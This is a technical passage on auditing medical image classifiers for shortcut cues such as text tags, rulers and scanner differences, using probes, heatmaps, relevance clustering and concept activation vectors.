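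### Why visible text can be hard to classify early

Part of the difference between noise and squares may come from the averaging. Take the vertical-edge filter from the first section, with rows of (−1, 0, 1), and apply it to a flat grey area of a 224 by 224 image. Uniform noise between 0 and 0.15 has a standard deviation of 0.043 per pixel. The filter adds and subtracts six such pixels, so its output has a standard deviation of

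$$\sqrt{6} \times 0.043 \approx 0.106$$

After the ReLU removes the negative half, the average activation is about 0.04, and this is true in every flat part of the image.

Now add a white square 20 pixels wide instead, with brightness 0.95 on a background of 0.10. The filter gives 2.55 along the square's left edge, in two columns of about 20 cells each. Averaged over the whole map, that comes to

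$$\frac{40 \times 2.55}{224 \times 224} \approx 0.002$$

The noise changes the average twenty times as much as the square does, although the square is obvious in a plot of the map and the noise is barely visible. The square's change of 0.002 is easily lost among the differences between patients' ribs. A later channel that responds to squares and hardly anything else would solve this, because its average would be near zero for every image without a square.

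Visual inspection and the probe give different results partly because a viewer notices a map's maximum activation, while the probe uses the mean. A probe fitted to each map's maximum might well detect a square or a text tag at an earlier layer. For small cues, it seems worth fitting both a mean probe and a maximum probe.

Text also appears late in networks where the probes do not average maps, so averaging isn't the whole explanation. In *Dyslexify*, Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) studied CLIP networks, which learn to match images with captions. They printed a wrong label on each photograph, then trained one probe to predict the printed word and another to predict the real object. Accuracy for the object rose gradually through the layers. Accuracy for the word was low at first, rose sharply in the second half, and exceeded 99% at the last layer.

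These networks are vision transformers, which cut the image into patches and use attention heads to pass information between them. The probes used only a summary vector that collects information from the patches. Information about the strokes was presumably in the patches from the beginning, but it reached the summary vector late. The heads that focused most on text were all in the second half of the network. Switching off a small set of heads improved accuracy on the misleading images by up to 22%, which is evidence that the networks used the text and didn't just encode it. The probes alone could not provide that evidence.

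### Exchanging blocks between clean and biased networks

*On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (Tsoy and Konstantinov, 2025) measures the depth of shortcuts without probes. One of its cues, a handwritten digit blended into the top left corner of a small photograph, resembles a text tag. The digit matched the photograph's class almost every time in the biased training data and was random in the clean data.

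Each network was divided into six blocks. The contribution of the first two, for example, was measured by training them on clean data and the other four on biased data. If this network makes fewer errors on clean test images than one trained entirely on biased data, the first two blocks of the fully biased network must have helped create its shortcut. Repeating this with one more clean block each time gives each block's contribution.

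| Network and cue | Block 0 | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 | Block 4 | Block 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, digit | 2.4% | 10.5% | 26.1% | 45.6% | 15.7% | 0.1% |
| VGG-11, digit | −0.5% | 1.5% | 17.8% | 72.3% | 9.1% | 0.0% |
| ConvNeXt-T, digit | −1.8% | 6.7% | 24.6% | 67.6% | 3.3% | −0.1% |
| DeiT-Ti, digit | 1.1% | 40.3% | 39.5% | 15.1% | 4.3% | 0.1% |
| ResNet-18, background | 6.7% | 11.7% | 18.9% | 27.2% | 35.4% | 0.4% |

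Block 0 is the first convolution and block 5 is the final linear layer. In the first three networks, which are all CNNs, the digit's largest contribution came from block 3, well past the middle. The first convolution contributed almost nothing, although its filters must respond to the digit's strokes. These networks started from ImageNet weights, so they already had edge filters. In networks trained from scratch, however, the first layer contributed. DeiT-Ti, a vision transformer, encoded the same digit much earlier, so a rule based on CNNs may not hold for transformers.

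The background row comes from photographs of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds. The background fills most of the picture, yet ResNet-18 encoded it later than the small digit, so covering a large area is apparently not enough to make a cue appear early. Noise is also widespread, but it probably appears early because it is simple.

Tsoy and Konstantinov conclude that shortcuts are spread over the whole network, and no single block accounted for the full effect in their tests. Training with the digit raised ResNet-18's error from 4.3% to 25.3%, but about three-quarters of the increase disappeared when the final linear layer alone was trained on clean data. The network still had useful features of the real object, but its final layer gave more weight to the digit. In this sense, an early layer registers a tag and a later one ties it to the class.

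### Drains and scanners in real radiographs

Real datasets don't come with a matching copy that lacks the shortcut cue, so an auditor has to compare groups of images. Pedersen and colleagues did this with MedCLIP, a CLIP network for medical images. They attached 17 probes to its frozen image encoder, a ResNet-50, with one after each of its 16 building blocks and one after the final averaging step. They trained the probes on three tasks and plotted the probes' confidence separately for each group.

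The first task was detecting pneumothorax in the NIH images, with and without chest drains. All the curves stayed low for the first 13 blocks and then separated. Positive images reached a confidence between 0.35 and 0.41, while negative ones stayed below 0.25. Pedersen and colleagues consider this consistent with the late appearance of the added squares.

The main separation at block 13 is between sick and healthy patients, not between images with and without drains. A network that recognised the collapsed lung at that depth would produce much the same separation. Among the negative images, the probe was more confident on those with drains. It may have wrongly called them positive because of the drain, or it may have been more certain that they were negative. Plotting the predicted probability would show which. The final probe's AUC was 0.840 with drains and 0.812 without, a small difference.

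The drain labels are another problem. Those for the negative images came from a network trained only on pneumothorax cases. It marked drains in 10,494 of the 22,931 negative test images, which seems far too many. It also missed some, since three of the five images the researchers inspected had a visible drain despite the label "no drain".

The other two tasks, pneumothorax and an enlarged heart, used PadChest images from two makes of scanner. For pneumothorax, all the curves spiked at block 3, and the highest reached 0.42. For an enlarged heart, the curves stayed close together at about 0.23 to 0.28, with smaller rises between blocks 4 and 6 and at block 13. Pedersen and colleagues thought the early spike might indicate a diffuse scanner cue.

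The pneumothorax and enlarged-heart tasks used the same images and the same frozen network, so the network encoded the scanner equally well in both and only the labels differed. In the training images, pneumothorax was almost eight times as common with one scanner as with the other (0.64% against 0.08%), while an enlarged heart was about equally common with both (9.3% against 8.7%). Identifying the scanner could therefore help a probe predict pneumothorax but could hardly help it predict an enlarged heart.

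The AUCs fit this explanation. The final probe's AUC for pneumothorax was 0.875 over all the images but only 0.801 and 0.852 within the two scanner groups. Zech and colleagues found the same pattern in their pooled hospital data. Ranking the PadChest test images by scanner alone would give an AUC of about 0.73.

Even so, the spike at block 3 is weak evidence about depth. It occurred in both scanner groups, and only 0.4% of the images were positive, so high confidence on the negatives may just reflect how rare the disease is. One of the groups had only four positive test images. Even a clear difference between the groups would have been hard to attribute to noise, because that scanner's images also had an "R" marker.

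### Heatmaps from the last layer and from all layers

A last-layer heatmap can look reassuring when the cue is a texture. Dack and Dai (2025), in *Understanding Dataset Bias in Medical Imaging*, trained networks to identify which of four public collections a chest radiograph came from. They cropped the images to the lungs and put black patches over the top corners, where markers usually appear. A ResNet-50 still achieved an F1 score of 99.28% (F1 combines precision and sensitivity).

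The network's Grad-CAM heatmaps from the last layer mostly highlighted the lungs, although its task had nothing to do with disease. It was evidently using something about how the lung tissue looked in each collection. Many people would take similar heatmaps from a pneumonia classifier as a good sign.

Two further tests suggest that most of the cue was in fine texture and some was in overall brightness. Cutting the images into patches and shuffling them destroys the anatomy but keeps the local texture, and the score stayed at 97.81%. Shuffling all the pixels leaves only the distribution of brightness, and the score fell to 62.52%, still far above the 25% expected from guessing. A heatmap can show that the network used the lung region, but it can't distinguish texture from disease within that region.

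In the supplement to *Understanding Dataset Bias in Medical Imaging*, the researchers averaged Grad-CAM over all layers instead of using only the last one. This changed little for the cropped images. For images reduced to organ outlines, the last-layer maps looked almost random, while the averaged maps covered more of the anatomy and seemed more orderly. The researchers compared the maps by eye and did not measure which was more accurate.

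Averaging heatmaps over layers is a poor way to find the depth of a cue because it discards the differences between layers. It also mixes early maps, which are less specific to the class, with late ones, and the result depends on how one scales each map beforehand. Separate heatmaps for the end of each block preserve these differences and take no more computation.

### Which layers to inspect

For a CNN such as DenseNet-169, these results suggest the following starting points.

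| Suspected cue | Where to look first | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Scanner noise, blur, brightness | Probes at the first convolution and the end of block 1 | Good for added noise, weak for real scanners |
| Text, side markers, drains | Early maps to find the position, then probes and class activation maps from block 3 onwards | Good for added squares and digits, weak for drains |
| Wide black borders | Probes from block 1 onwards | No direct measurements |
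| Unknown | Probes at the end of every block | Follows from the variation between networks |

The entry for borders is a guess based on their size and simplicity. A black border 20 pixels wide covers almost a third of a 224-pixel image, so it should change the channel averages from the first layer. A thin frame line covers much less and may behave more like text. The finger radiograph in the previous section helps little here because its frame was visible at every depth.

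The evidence that noise appears in earlier layers than small shapes is stronger than the evidence for any particular layer number. It comes from controlled experiments on two kinds of medical image, but mostly with synthetic cues and small CNNs. The depth at which the same corner digit appeared varied so much between architectures that an auditor should treat the table as a first guess and still fit a probe at the end of each block. For DenseNet-169, this requires four small classifiers, which can all use activations from a single pass through the images.

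## Searching a whole dataset for cues nobody has listed

Training a linear probe for a cue requires images labelled for that cue, so probes can find only cues someone already suspects. To find an unlisted cue, such as the text on Mount Sinai's emergency radiographs, an auditor has to look through the images without knowing what to look for. The network's activations can help by grouping images that the network processes similarly.

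### The images that most activate each channel

The simplest search starts from a channel instead of an image. The auditor runs the whole dataset through the network, reduces the channel's feature map for each image to one number (its maximum, mean or norm), and looks at the nine or so images with the highest values. If they all contain a ruler, the channel probably responds to rulers.

This search takes fairly little storage and time. Storing one number per map for the last block of DenseNet-169, across all the radiographs in MURA, requires 67 million numbers, or about 270 megabytes. The full 10 by 10 maps would take a hundred times as much space. At five seconds per channel, one person can look at the top images for all 1,664 channels in under two and a half hours.

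For small cues, as in the earlier ranking example, a channel's maximum activation is usually a better summary than its mean. Storing the position of each maximum is also useful, because a channel whose maxima cluster in one corner of the image can be flagged as suspicious without viewing any radiographs, although zero padding can cause the same pattern.

The top images are easy to misread when a cue is common. If 90% of the radiographs contain text, the probability that nine random ones all contain it is $0.9^9$, or about 39%. If only 5% contain text, the probability is about two in a trillion. Showing nine random images next to the top nine lets the viewer see roughly how common the cue is in the dataset.

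*Ensuring Medical AI Safety* points out two other limits. Several channels may respond to the same cue, and one channel may respond to several unrelated things. In the second case, the top nine images may show only the thing that activates the channel most strongly, so they could all contain metal screws and none contain the text tag that also activates it. Including some lower-ranked images, say from around the 90th percentile, makes this less likely.

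The same paper describes a variant that sorts the images by the channel's relevance to a class instead of its activation. In the last layer of a network like DenseNet-169, each channel has one fixed weight, and if that weight is positive, sorting by relevance gives the same list as sorting by mean activation. Relevance still helps decide which channels to look at first, since those with weights near zero hardly affect the diagnosis. In earlier layers the two lists can differ, because a channel's effect there depends on what else is in the image.

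### Matching channels to anatomy

Much of this inspection can be automated if the auditor knows where the anatomy is. In *From explanation to intervention*, Ngan, Mansouri-Benssassi and colleagues (2024) trained a VGG-16, an older 16-layer CNN, on 400 CheXpert radiographs to detect pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs). They then matched the 512 channels in its last convolutional layer to parts of the chest.

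A separate object detector located nine regions in each radiograph: the trachea, the upper mediastinum (the space between the lungs), the outline of the heart, both collarbones, both hila (where airways and vessels enter the lungs) and both costophrenic angles (the lower outer corners of the lungs). The researchers corrected its mistakes by hand. They then enlarged each feature map to the size of the image and compared its active area with each region using intersection over union, the area the two share divided by the total area they cover together.

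An overlap above 0.5 counted as a hit. Ngan and colleagues assigned a channel to the region it hit most often, but only if it hit that region in more than 70% of the training images. They also left out channels that often hit more than two regions.

A channel that matches none of the nine regions is a candidate for inspection, but it may not be responding to a shortcut cue. The lungs are not among the nine regions, so a channel that responded to both entire lungs would probably match nothing. A channel can also fail to match a region because its active area is much larger than that region. If the active area is 60 cells and contains an entire 10-cell hilum, the overlap is only 10/60, or 0.17.

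A channel that matches a body part may still be responding to a shortcut cue. To explain the network, the researchers extracted a small decision tree that imitates its predictions, and two of the tree's five channels matched the right collarbone. A doctor who reviewed them saw no connection with pleural effusion. Ngan and colleagues suggest that the collarbone may help identify the patient's position during imaging. If so, these channels could be picking up a cue to how ill the patient was.

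The unmatched channels seem to have been mostly uninformative. A decision tree built only from channels that hit any given region in at most five images had a sensitivity of 48.5% and a specificity of 64.0%, not much better than guessing. But the researchers had removed images with artefacts or large supporting devices before training, so the study did not test whether the method finds text tags. Their training method also encouraged each class to rely on a few strongly activated channels, and an ordinary network's channels may be harder to match.

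To look for tags, one could add the area outside the body and the four corners of the image as regions. The 70% rule would have to change, because a channel that detects a tag found in 30% of the images could never satisfy it. Counting hits only among the images that strongly activate the channel would solve this.

### Clustering images by relevance

Anatomical matching needs a detector for each body part, and it is of little use for skin lesions, which have no fixed anatomy. A more general approach groups images for which the network seems to reach its prediction in the same way. This requires relevance scores, often computed with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP).

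LRP starts with the score for one class and passes it backwards through the network, dividing it at each step among the activations that produced it. In its basic form, the relevance of activation $a_j$ is

$$R_j = \sum_k \frac{a_j w_{jk}}{\sum_{i} a_i w_{ik}}\, R_k$$

where $w_{jk}$ is the weight from $j$ to unit $k$ of the next layer, and $R_k$ is the relevance of that unit. (Practical versions modify the fraction to avoid dividing by numbers close to zero.) In the first section's example, the text channel receives a relevance of 0.10 and the lung channel 0.60, and the next step back divides the 0.10 among the activations that made the text channel respond. Continuing to the first layer gives a heatmap of the input image, but one can also stop at any layer and read off a relevance for each channel.

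Spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy) clusters input heatmaps. Lapuschkin and colleagues devised it and found that a classifier had been recognising horses partly by a photographer's watermark. The auditor computes a heatmap for every image in one class, measures the distance between each pair of heatmaps, groups similar ones and looks at the images in any small or isolated group. It is important to work within one class because the clusters may otherwise just reproduce the classes.

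Clustering heatmaps works for a watermark that is always in the same corner, but poorly for a ruler that can be anywhere. Take three invented images of melanomas, each with the lesion in the centre. The first has a ruler at the top, the second has one at the bottom and the third has none. With the relevance at the top, centre and bottom as the three entries, suppose their heatmaps are

$$(0.8,\ 0.3,\ 0), \quad (0,\ 0.4,\ 0.7), \quad (0,\ 0.5,\ 0)$$

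A common measure of distance is the cosine distance, which is 0 for two lists of numbers in the same proportions and 1 for two lists that have nothing in common:

$$d(u,v) = 1 - \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

We can also describe the same images by the relevance of two channels, one for rulers and one for lesions, taking each channel's maximum over all positions. This gives (0.8, 0.3), (0.7, 0.4) and (0, 0.5).

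| Pair of images | Distance between heatmaps | Distance between channel relevances |
|---|---|---|
| Ruler at top, ruler at bottom | 0.83 | 0.01 |
| Ruler at top, no ruler | 0.65 | 0.65 |

The first image's heatmap is closer to that of the image without a ruler than to that of the other image with one, even though the two images with rulers are almost identical when compared by channel. For this reason, the latent version of SpRAy clusters channel relevances from a layer inside the network. It can also pick up diffuse cues, which have no position.

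*Understanding the (Extra-)Ordinary* (2023) introduces a related method, prototypical concept-based explanations (PCX). It takes the channel relevances of one class and fits a Gaussian mixture to them, which describes them as several overlapping clouds of points. The centre of each cloud is a prototype, a typical way the network arrives at that class. The auditor interprets a prototype by looking at the images nearest to it and the channels with the highest relevance. PCX users look at every prototype, including those of the largest clouds, whereas SpRAy users tend to look for isolated groups.

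### Clustering channels and directions

The relevances form a table with one row per image and one column per channel. SpRAy and PCX compare rows, but comparing columns shows which channels the network uses on the same images. If a few channels matter only when a plaster is present, their columns will be similar to each other and different from those of channels for skin and lesions. To find such channels, the auditor computes the cosine distance between every pair of columns, uses a method such as UMAP to draw the channels as points on a plane, and inspects the points that lie apart from the rest.

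This works best when the network has several channels for the same feature. If only one channel detects text, it could appear alone on the plot, but so could any other channel that is the only one for its feature.

*DORA* (Bykov, Deb and colleagues, 2022) proposes a search that does not need the dataset. For each channel, a program generates an artificial image that activates that channel as strongly as possible, then records how strongly the other channels respond. Two channels are similar if they respond to each other's images. The search might find a channel for a cue that is missing from the auditor's sample. But it uses only activations, so it can't distinguish a text channel that affects the diagnosis from one that the network learned in earlier training on everyday photographs and no longer uses.

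A cue may also be spread over many channels, none of which responds to it alone. Neuhaus and colleagues therefore used principal component analysis to find the 128 directions in activation space along which the activations vary most. They ranked these directions by how confidently the network classified images along each one, and people judged whether the images showed the object or something unrelated.

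Such a search finds common cues more easily than rare ones. If a cue is present in a share $p$ of the images and shifts the activations by a distance $s$, it adds a variance of $p(1-p)s^2$ along that direction. This is $0.25s^2$ at 50% and about $0.01s^2$ at 1%, so the rare cue needs a shift about five times as large to add the same variance. The direction for a ruler that appears in 1% of the images could easily fall outside the first 128 components. Searches for outliers can miss common cues instead, because a cue that appears in half the images of a class is not unusual.

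### Rulers, timestamps and pacemakers

*Ensuring Medical AI Safety* reports the most useful comparison of these methods on medical images. The researchers trained a ResNet-50 and a VGG-16 on several datasets, some with added cues, and checked whether each search revealed the cues.

Rulers in ISIC2019 gave the same result as the invented example. For the melanoma images, the researchers used relevances from after the third of the ResNet-50's four blocks. When they clustered the input heatmaps, images with the black circle of a microscope's field of view formed a group, because the circle is always in about the same place, but images with rulers were scattered across the plot. When they clustered the channel relevances, the images with rulers formed their own group. DORA and relevance clustering also found outlying channels for rulers, and DORA found some for white hairs.

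HyperKvasir is a collection of images from inside the digestive tract. The researchers printed a timestamp on 10% of the training images that showed disease. The timestamp was a strong shortcut, and adding it to test images of both classes lowered the ResNet-50's accuracy from 97% to 62%. The channels for the timestamp formed a coherent group among the other channels but did not stand out as outliers, so a person could easily overlook them unless they already knew about the timestamp. The images with timestamps did form a clear outlying cluster, and PCX produced a prototype for them.

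The table also includes two cues that were already in the data. Insertion tubes appear mainly in HyperKvasir images without disease, and pacemakers appear more often in CheXpert patients with an enlarged heart. The researchers created the brightness cue by brightening 10% of the CheXpert images with an enlarged heart.

| Cue | Clustering images by channel relevance | Clustering channels by relevance | PCX |
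|---|---|---|---|
| Ruler (ISIC2019) | Separate cluster | Outliers | Not reported |
| Timestamp (HyperKvasir) | Outlying cluster | Coherent group, no outlier | Clear prototype |
| Insertion tube (HyperKvasir) | Coherent cluster, no outlier | Coherent group | Clear prototype |
| Pacemaker (CheXpert) | Outlying cluster | Outliers | No clear prototype |
| Brightness (CheXpert) | Outlying cluster | Nothing visible | Prototype |

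No method did well on every cue. Clustering images did best overall, probably because an image with a cue is still recognisable when the cue affects many channels slightly. Clustering channels failed on brightness, where even the top images of the right channels were hard to interpret because nothing in them looks out of place. PCX did well where the cue was common. In an experiment on heart tracings, the researchers added static noise to half the recordings of one class. The noisy recordings formed a coherent cluster and did not show up as outliers, and one PCX prototype covered exactly half the test data.

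A real search would probably go less well than these results suggest. The researchers had added the cues themselves or knew them from earlier work, so they could recognise the right cluster. They do not say how many other clusters an auditor would have had to examine, or whether someone without their knowledge would have found the timestamp. A fairer test would give the network and the images to people who don't know which cue is present and count how many find it.

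### Starting from a suspected source

An auditor may suspect that a network exploits a patient's sex, the scanner or the hospital without knowing which pixels reveal it. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025) introduces OSCAR, a method for this situation. It needs labels for the suspected variable but not for the cue in the image.

OSCAR compares the network under audit with two others. One is trained to predict the suspected variable, such as sex. The other is trained to make the same diagnosis as the audited network, but on data in which the disease is about equally common in both sexes. If the audited network uses sex as a shortcut, its heatmaps should resemble the sex classifier's in ways that those of the network trained on balanced data do not.

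To measure this, the researchers divide every heatmap into blocks, rank the blocks by their average value and take each block's median rank over all test images. This gives one list of ranks per network. They then use linear regression to remove whatever the balanced network's list can predict from the other two lists, and correlate what is left. With $n$ blocks, and with the remainders for the audited network and the sex classifier standardised as $z^{A}_r$ and $z^{S}_r$, the partial correlation is

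$$\rho = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{r=1}^{n} z^{A}_r\, z^{S}_r$$

Each block contributes one product to the sum, so plotting the products gives a map of where the agreement comes from.

In the main chest experiment, the researchers chose 10,000 CheXpert images so that all but 25 of the women and only 25 of the men had a pleural effusion. The partial correlation was between 0.90 and 0.92 for a ResNet-50, depending on the blocks, and between 0.76 and 0.80 for InceptionV3, another CNN. Across all the experiments, which also covered faces and brain scans, it ranged from 0.76 to 0.97. It fell towards zero as the researchers added more of these exceptions to the chest data.

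A linear probe would have missed this change. A probe on the ResNet-50's final features predicted sex with an AUC of 0.924 for the network trained on the most skewed data and 0.909 for the one trained on balanced data. Both networks encoded the patient's sex almost equally well, but only the first relied on it heavily. OSCAR comes closer to measuring how much a network relies on a cue, although a correlation between heatmaps doesn't prove that changing the cue would change the prediction.

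The method assumes that the images are roughly aligned, and its use of the median makes it poor at detecting some text tags. If a side marker is in the upper left corner of 40% of the images, the median rank of that corner depends mostly on the other 60%. The marker could determine the prediction in every image where it appears and still be missing from the final map. The test also probably overstates significance, because it treats the blocks as independent. The last layer of a ResNet-50 has only 7 by 7 cells for a 224 by 224 pixel image, so many neighbouring blocks in an enlarged Grad-CAM heatmap are nearly identical. This could make a weak correlation look significant, though it hardly matters for a correlation of 0.9.

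Achara, Manickam and colleagues (2026), in *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups*, addressed the problem with the median by computing a separate map for each image. They then made a second map for each image by swapping the roles of the balanced network and the classifier for the suspected variable. This second map shows where the audited network agrees with the balanced one, which is presumably where it uses legitimate evidence. They joined the two maps and sorted the images into eight recurring patterns, the shortcut groups. They preferred to sort with non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF), which describes each image as a mixture of patterns, so an image can belong partly to several groups.

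To test whether the groups are useful, they fitted the groups on half of the test images and recorded each group's error rate. They then ranked the other half by expected risk and counted how many of the network's errors were in the riskiest fifth. A random fifth would contain 20% of the errors on average.

| Dataset | Suspected variable | ResNet-50 | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| CheXpert (effusion) | Sex | 40.2% | 57.1% |
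| Camelyon17 (tumour in lymph nodes) | Hospital | 46.2% | 43.4% |
| ISIC2019 (melanoma) | Source collection | 31.5% | 40.2% |

With two sets of everyday photographs included, the figures ranged from 31.5% to 73.8%. An auditor who can review only a fifth of the images would see about 1.6 to 3.7 times as many errors as in a random sample of the same size.

Despite these figures, the choice of images changed considerably when the researchers retrained the networks. The riskiest fifths from two training runs shared between 26% and 53% of their images. Two random fifths would share 20%, so the lowest agreement, for the ResNet-50 on ISIC2019, was barely better than chance. A group can also have many errors just because its images are difficult.

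The maps can also be misleading because the product of two negative numbers is positive. A block can be bright either because both networks ranked it as more important than expected or because both ranked it as less important. Separating the two cases before plotting the map removes the ambiguity.

The researchers also covered the eighth of the image with the highest shortcut contributions and measured the accuracy gap between the best and worst subgroups. For the vision transformer on CheXpert, covering the areas from the group maps narrowed the gap by 7.3 percentage points, while covering random areas widened it by 23.2. For the ResNet-50, covering the areas from the group maps narrowed the gap by 5.9 points and covering random areas narrowed it by 5.7, so the location made no visible difference. On Camelyon17, the gap widened for both networks. The cue to the hospital there is probably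 the staining and the scanner's colours, which covering part of the image doesn't remove.

### Vision transformers

Most of these searches were designed for CNNs. A vision transformer represents each image patch as a list of numbers, and the closest equivalent to a feature map is the set of values at one position in that list across all patches. Searches that compare images are fairly easy to adapt because they only require a relevance method that works for transformers, but searches that interpret single channels are harder to adapt.

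A standard vision transformer has no ReLU after its last layer, so that layer's outputs can be negative, and a large value no longer means that a lot of some feature is present. Someone ranking images by each channel's activation should therefore look at both the highest-ranked and lowest-ranked images.

In *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*, clustering the images and PCX both clearly revealed the brightened CheXpert radiographs for a vision transformer too, but clustering the channels did not. On HyperKvasir, PCX found prototypes based on legitimate medical features but none for the added timestamp. This is worrying because adding the timestamp to the test images lowered the transformer's accuracy from 93% to 42%, a larger drop than for the ResNet-50.

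OSCAR gave similar results for a vision transformer and for CNNs, and its correlations were stable over 100 random seeds. In the shortcut-group tests, the transformer did better than the ResNet-50 on chest and skin images and slightly worse on lymph nodes, and its maps were often easier to interpret. These results depend on a good relevance method. Achara and colleagues used a version of LRP adapted to the transformer's attention heads.

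A search can skip the internal layers and analyse only an image's embedding, the final list of numbers that a network produces for it. In *ShortKit-ML*, Cajas, Marzullo and colleagues (2026) collected more than 20 detection methods, including SpRAy, in one toolkit. They ran 13 of these methods on CheXpert embeddings from seven networks, five of which were transformers. In each network, between six and eight methods flagged the patient's sex.

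Three of the 13 methods, including one based on principal components, also raised an alarm every time on artificial data with no shortcut. Without those three, the count was three to five out of ten. Any automated search is worth testing on data that can't contain a shortcut, such as embeddings with shuffled sex labels, before trusting its results. Even a reliable alarm with the real labels would mean only that the embedding encodes sex, which is true of most networks trained on chest radiographs.

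### Judging a cluster

All the searches produce groups of images or channels that someone has to interpret. For latent SpRAy, Anders and colleagues rank the classes by how cleanly their clusters separate, so that a reviewer can start with the most distinct. But an unusual cluster may contain a rare form of the disease rather than a shortcut cue. In the melanoma experiment, one of the outlying groups of channels responded to a bluish tint. This could be a genuine sign, because some melanomas look blue, or it could be the colour cast of one clinic's camera.

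It seems best to have a clinician and someone who knows how the images were made look at the clusters together. A dermatologist can say whether a cluster shows a real feature of melanoma, but may not know which camera took the pictures. A radiographer will often recognise why one machine prints a date in the corner. In Ngan and colleagues' study, one experienced medical professional reviewed the channels. That was enough to reject the collarbones, but with only one reviewer the study could not measure how often doctors would disagree.

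The reviewer should first try to name what the cluster's images have in common, preferably without knowing which images belong to it. If she looks at 20 images from the cluster mixed with 20 random images of the same class, and finds a text tag in 18 of the cluster images but only 3 of the random ones, the tag describes the cluster well. If she finds nothing, the cue may be spread across the image, and comparing the brightness or sharpness of the two sets may reveal more than looking at them.

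She should then check the heatmaps. If every image in the cluster has a tag but the relevance is all on the lesion, the tag may be incidental, for example because one clinic both adds tags and sees an unusual kind of lesion. She should also check whether the cue is more common in one class. A cluster of melanomas with rulers doesn't show that rulers are rarer among benign lesions, because the search didn't include benign lesions. Counting rulers in a random sample of each class is a quick way to find out.

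The hardest criterion to apply is whether the feature bears on the clinical question. A timestamp obviously doesn't, but a pacemaker is less clear, because people who have one are more likely to have heart disease, so a doctor might reasonably consider it when estimating a patient's risk. But if the task is to judge from the radiograph whether the heart is enlarged, the network should use the heart's size. If it relies on the pacemaker, it will miss enlarged hearts in patients without one. The reviewers need to agree on the exact question before they look at the clusters, or they may accept a feature just because it has a medical explanation.

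## Finding every image that carries a known cue

An auditor may find a few dozen examples of the same tag in a cluster of images, or among the images that most strongly activate one channel. She then needs to know how many other images have the tag and whether they mostly belong to one class. Searching for a rare cue by looking at every image is slow. *ICON decomposition* (2026) reports that, of the 25,331 images in the skin-lesion collection ISIC2019, 184 are annotated as containing plasters and 260 as containing rulers. At five seconds per image, checking the whole collection by eye would take about 35 hours. The network's activations can shorten the search by sorting the images so that those most likely to contain the cue come first.

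### Fitting a concept activation vector

The auditor chooses a layer and passes example images through the network, some with the cue and some without. For each image she records the maximum activation of every channel, which gives a list $a(x)$ with one number per channel. A linear classifier then learns to separate the two groups. Its weights form the concept activation vector (CAV), $h$, and any other image gets the score

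$$s = h^\top a(x) = \sum_k h_k\, a_k(x)$$

In an invented example with three channels, the CAV for a text tag has the weights in the first row:

| | Letter channel | Metal channel | Bone channel | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights $h$ | 0.9 | −0.3 | −0.1 | |
| Image with a tag | 2.0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.55 |
| Image with screws, no tag | 0.6 | 2.0 | 1.0 | −0.16 |

The letter channel responds slightly to the sharp edges of screws, so the classifier subtracts part of the metal channel to compensate. This improves the ranking, but the negative weight doesn't mean that adding a tag lowers the metal channel's activation. A better way to measure how a tag changes the activations is to subtract the mean activations of images without the cue from those of images with it. *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* recommends this difference vector, the Pattern-CAV, for correcting a network. To find images, it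 uses a support vector machine (SVM), a linear classifier that looks for the boundary with the widest margin between the groups.

Images with the cue are usually scarce at this stage, while comparison images are plentiful. Wenkmann and Garreau (2025) proved in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* that, under mild assumptions, a CAV's variance falls in proportion to $1/N$, where $N$ is the number of randomly chosen comparison images. Going from 30 to 300 comparison images thus cuts the variance to about a tenth. In their test on tabular data, the difference of means was also the most stable method for a given computing time. But their analysis keeps the positive examples fixed, so extra comparison images can't make up for an unrepresentative starting set, such as ten unusual rulers.

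A more serious problem is that the CAV may represent something that merely accompanies the cue. Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) demonstrated this in *Probing the Probes* with a ResNet-50 and 148 kinds of everyday object. For each object, they fitted a CAV, collected its false positives, and fitted a second CAV with those images as the positive examples. Although none of these images contained the object, the second CAV detected it with an average accuracy of 74%, compared with 81% for the first CAV and 50% for guessing. For cars, both CAVs seemed to respond to roads and vegetation.

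The same thing could easily happen with rulers. If all the ruler examples come from one clinic, the CAV may learn the tint of that clinic's camera, and if they are all melanomas, it may learn to recognise melanoma. Choosing comparison images from the same clinic and class removes most of this risk. High accuracy on the training images doesn't rule it out, because with so many activations and only 100 images, the classifier separated the training examples perfectly for all 148 objects.

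Reducing each map to one number also helps. When Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues kept a separate weight for every position, the CAV for buildings often relied on the upper corners of the image, perhaps because padding makes the corners detectable. Summing each map over its positions made this much less common.

### Ranking, correcting and refitting

Next, the auditor scores the whole dataset and looks at the highest-scoring images among those without a cue label. She labels the ones that have the cue, refits the CAV with the corrected labels, and ranks the images again. She stops when a round finds no more images with the cue. Each round adds examples that differ somewhat from the initial set, so the CAV should gradually depend less on that set.

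This procedure can also improve existing annotations. *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* shows images from the 99th percentile of scores among ISIC2019 images not labeled as having a ruler and CheXpert images not labeled as having a pacemaker. These images did contain rulers and pacemakers, which the annotators had missed. A similar search for skin markings found barely visible ink.

As described in the paper, the loop checks only high-scoring unlabelled images. An image wrongly labelled as having a ruler therefore stays among the positive examples and keeps distorting the CAV. Checking the lowest-scoring labelled images as well would catch most of these errors.

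The loop can also stop too early. If it starts from white rulers, black ones may score so low that nobody looks at them. Checking a random sample of the remaining images helps, but the sample has to be large. If 300 random images contain no ruler, the upper 95% confidence limit on the share with rulers is still about 1%. In ISIC2019, 1% would be roughly 250 images, almost as many as the annotators found in total.

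### How well the ranking works

*Ensuring Medical AI Safety* tested the rankings on images not used for fitting. It reported the AUC for telling images with the cue from images without it, and average precision, which is more informative for rare cues. To compute average precision, one finds the share of images with the cue among all images ranked so far, at each image that has the cue, and averages these shares. If the only three cue images are at ranks 1, 2 and 5, the shares are 1/1, 2/2 and 3/5, and the average precision is 0.87.

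AUC and average precision can differ greatly. In the last convolutional layer of a VGG-16, a CAV for timestamps had an AUC of 0.98 but an average precision of only 0.43. When clean images vastly outnumber images with the cue, a small share of clean images with high scores is enough to fill the top of the list.

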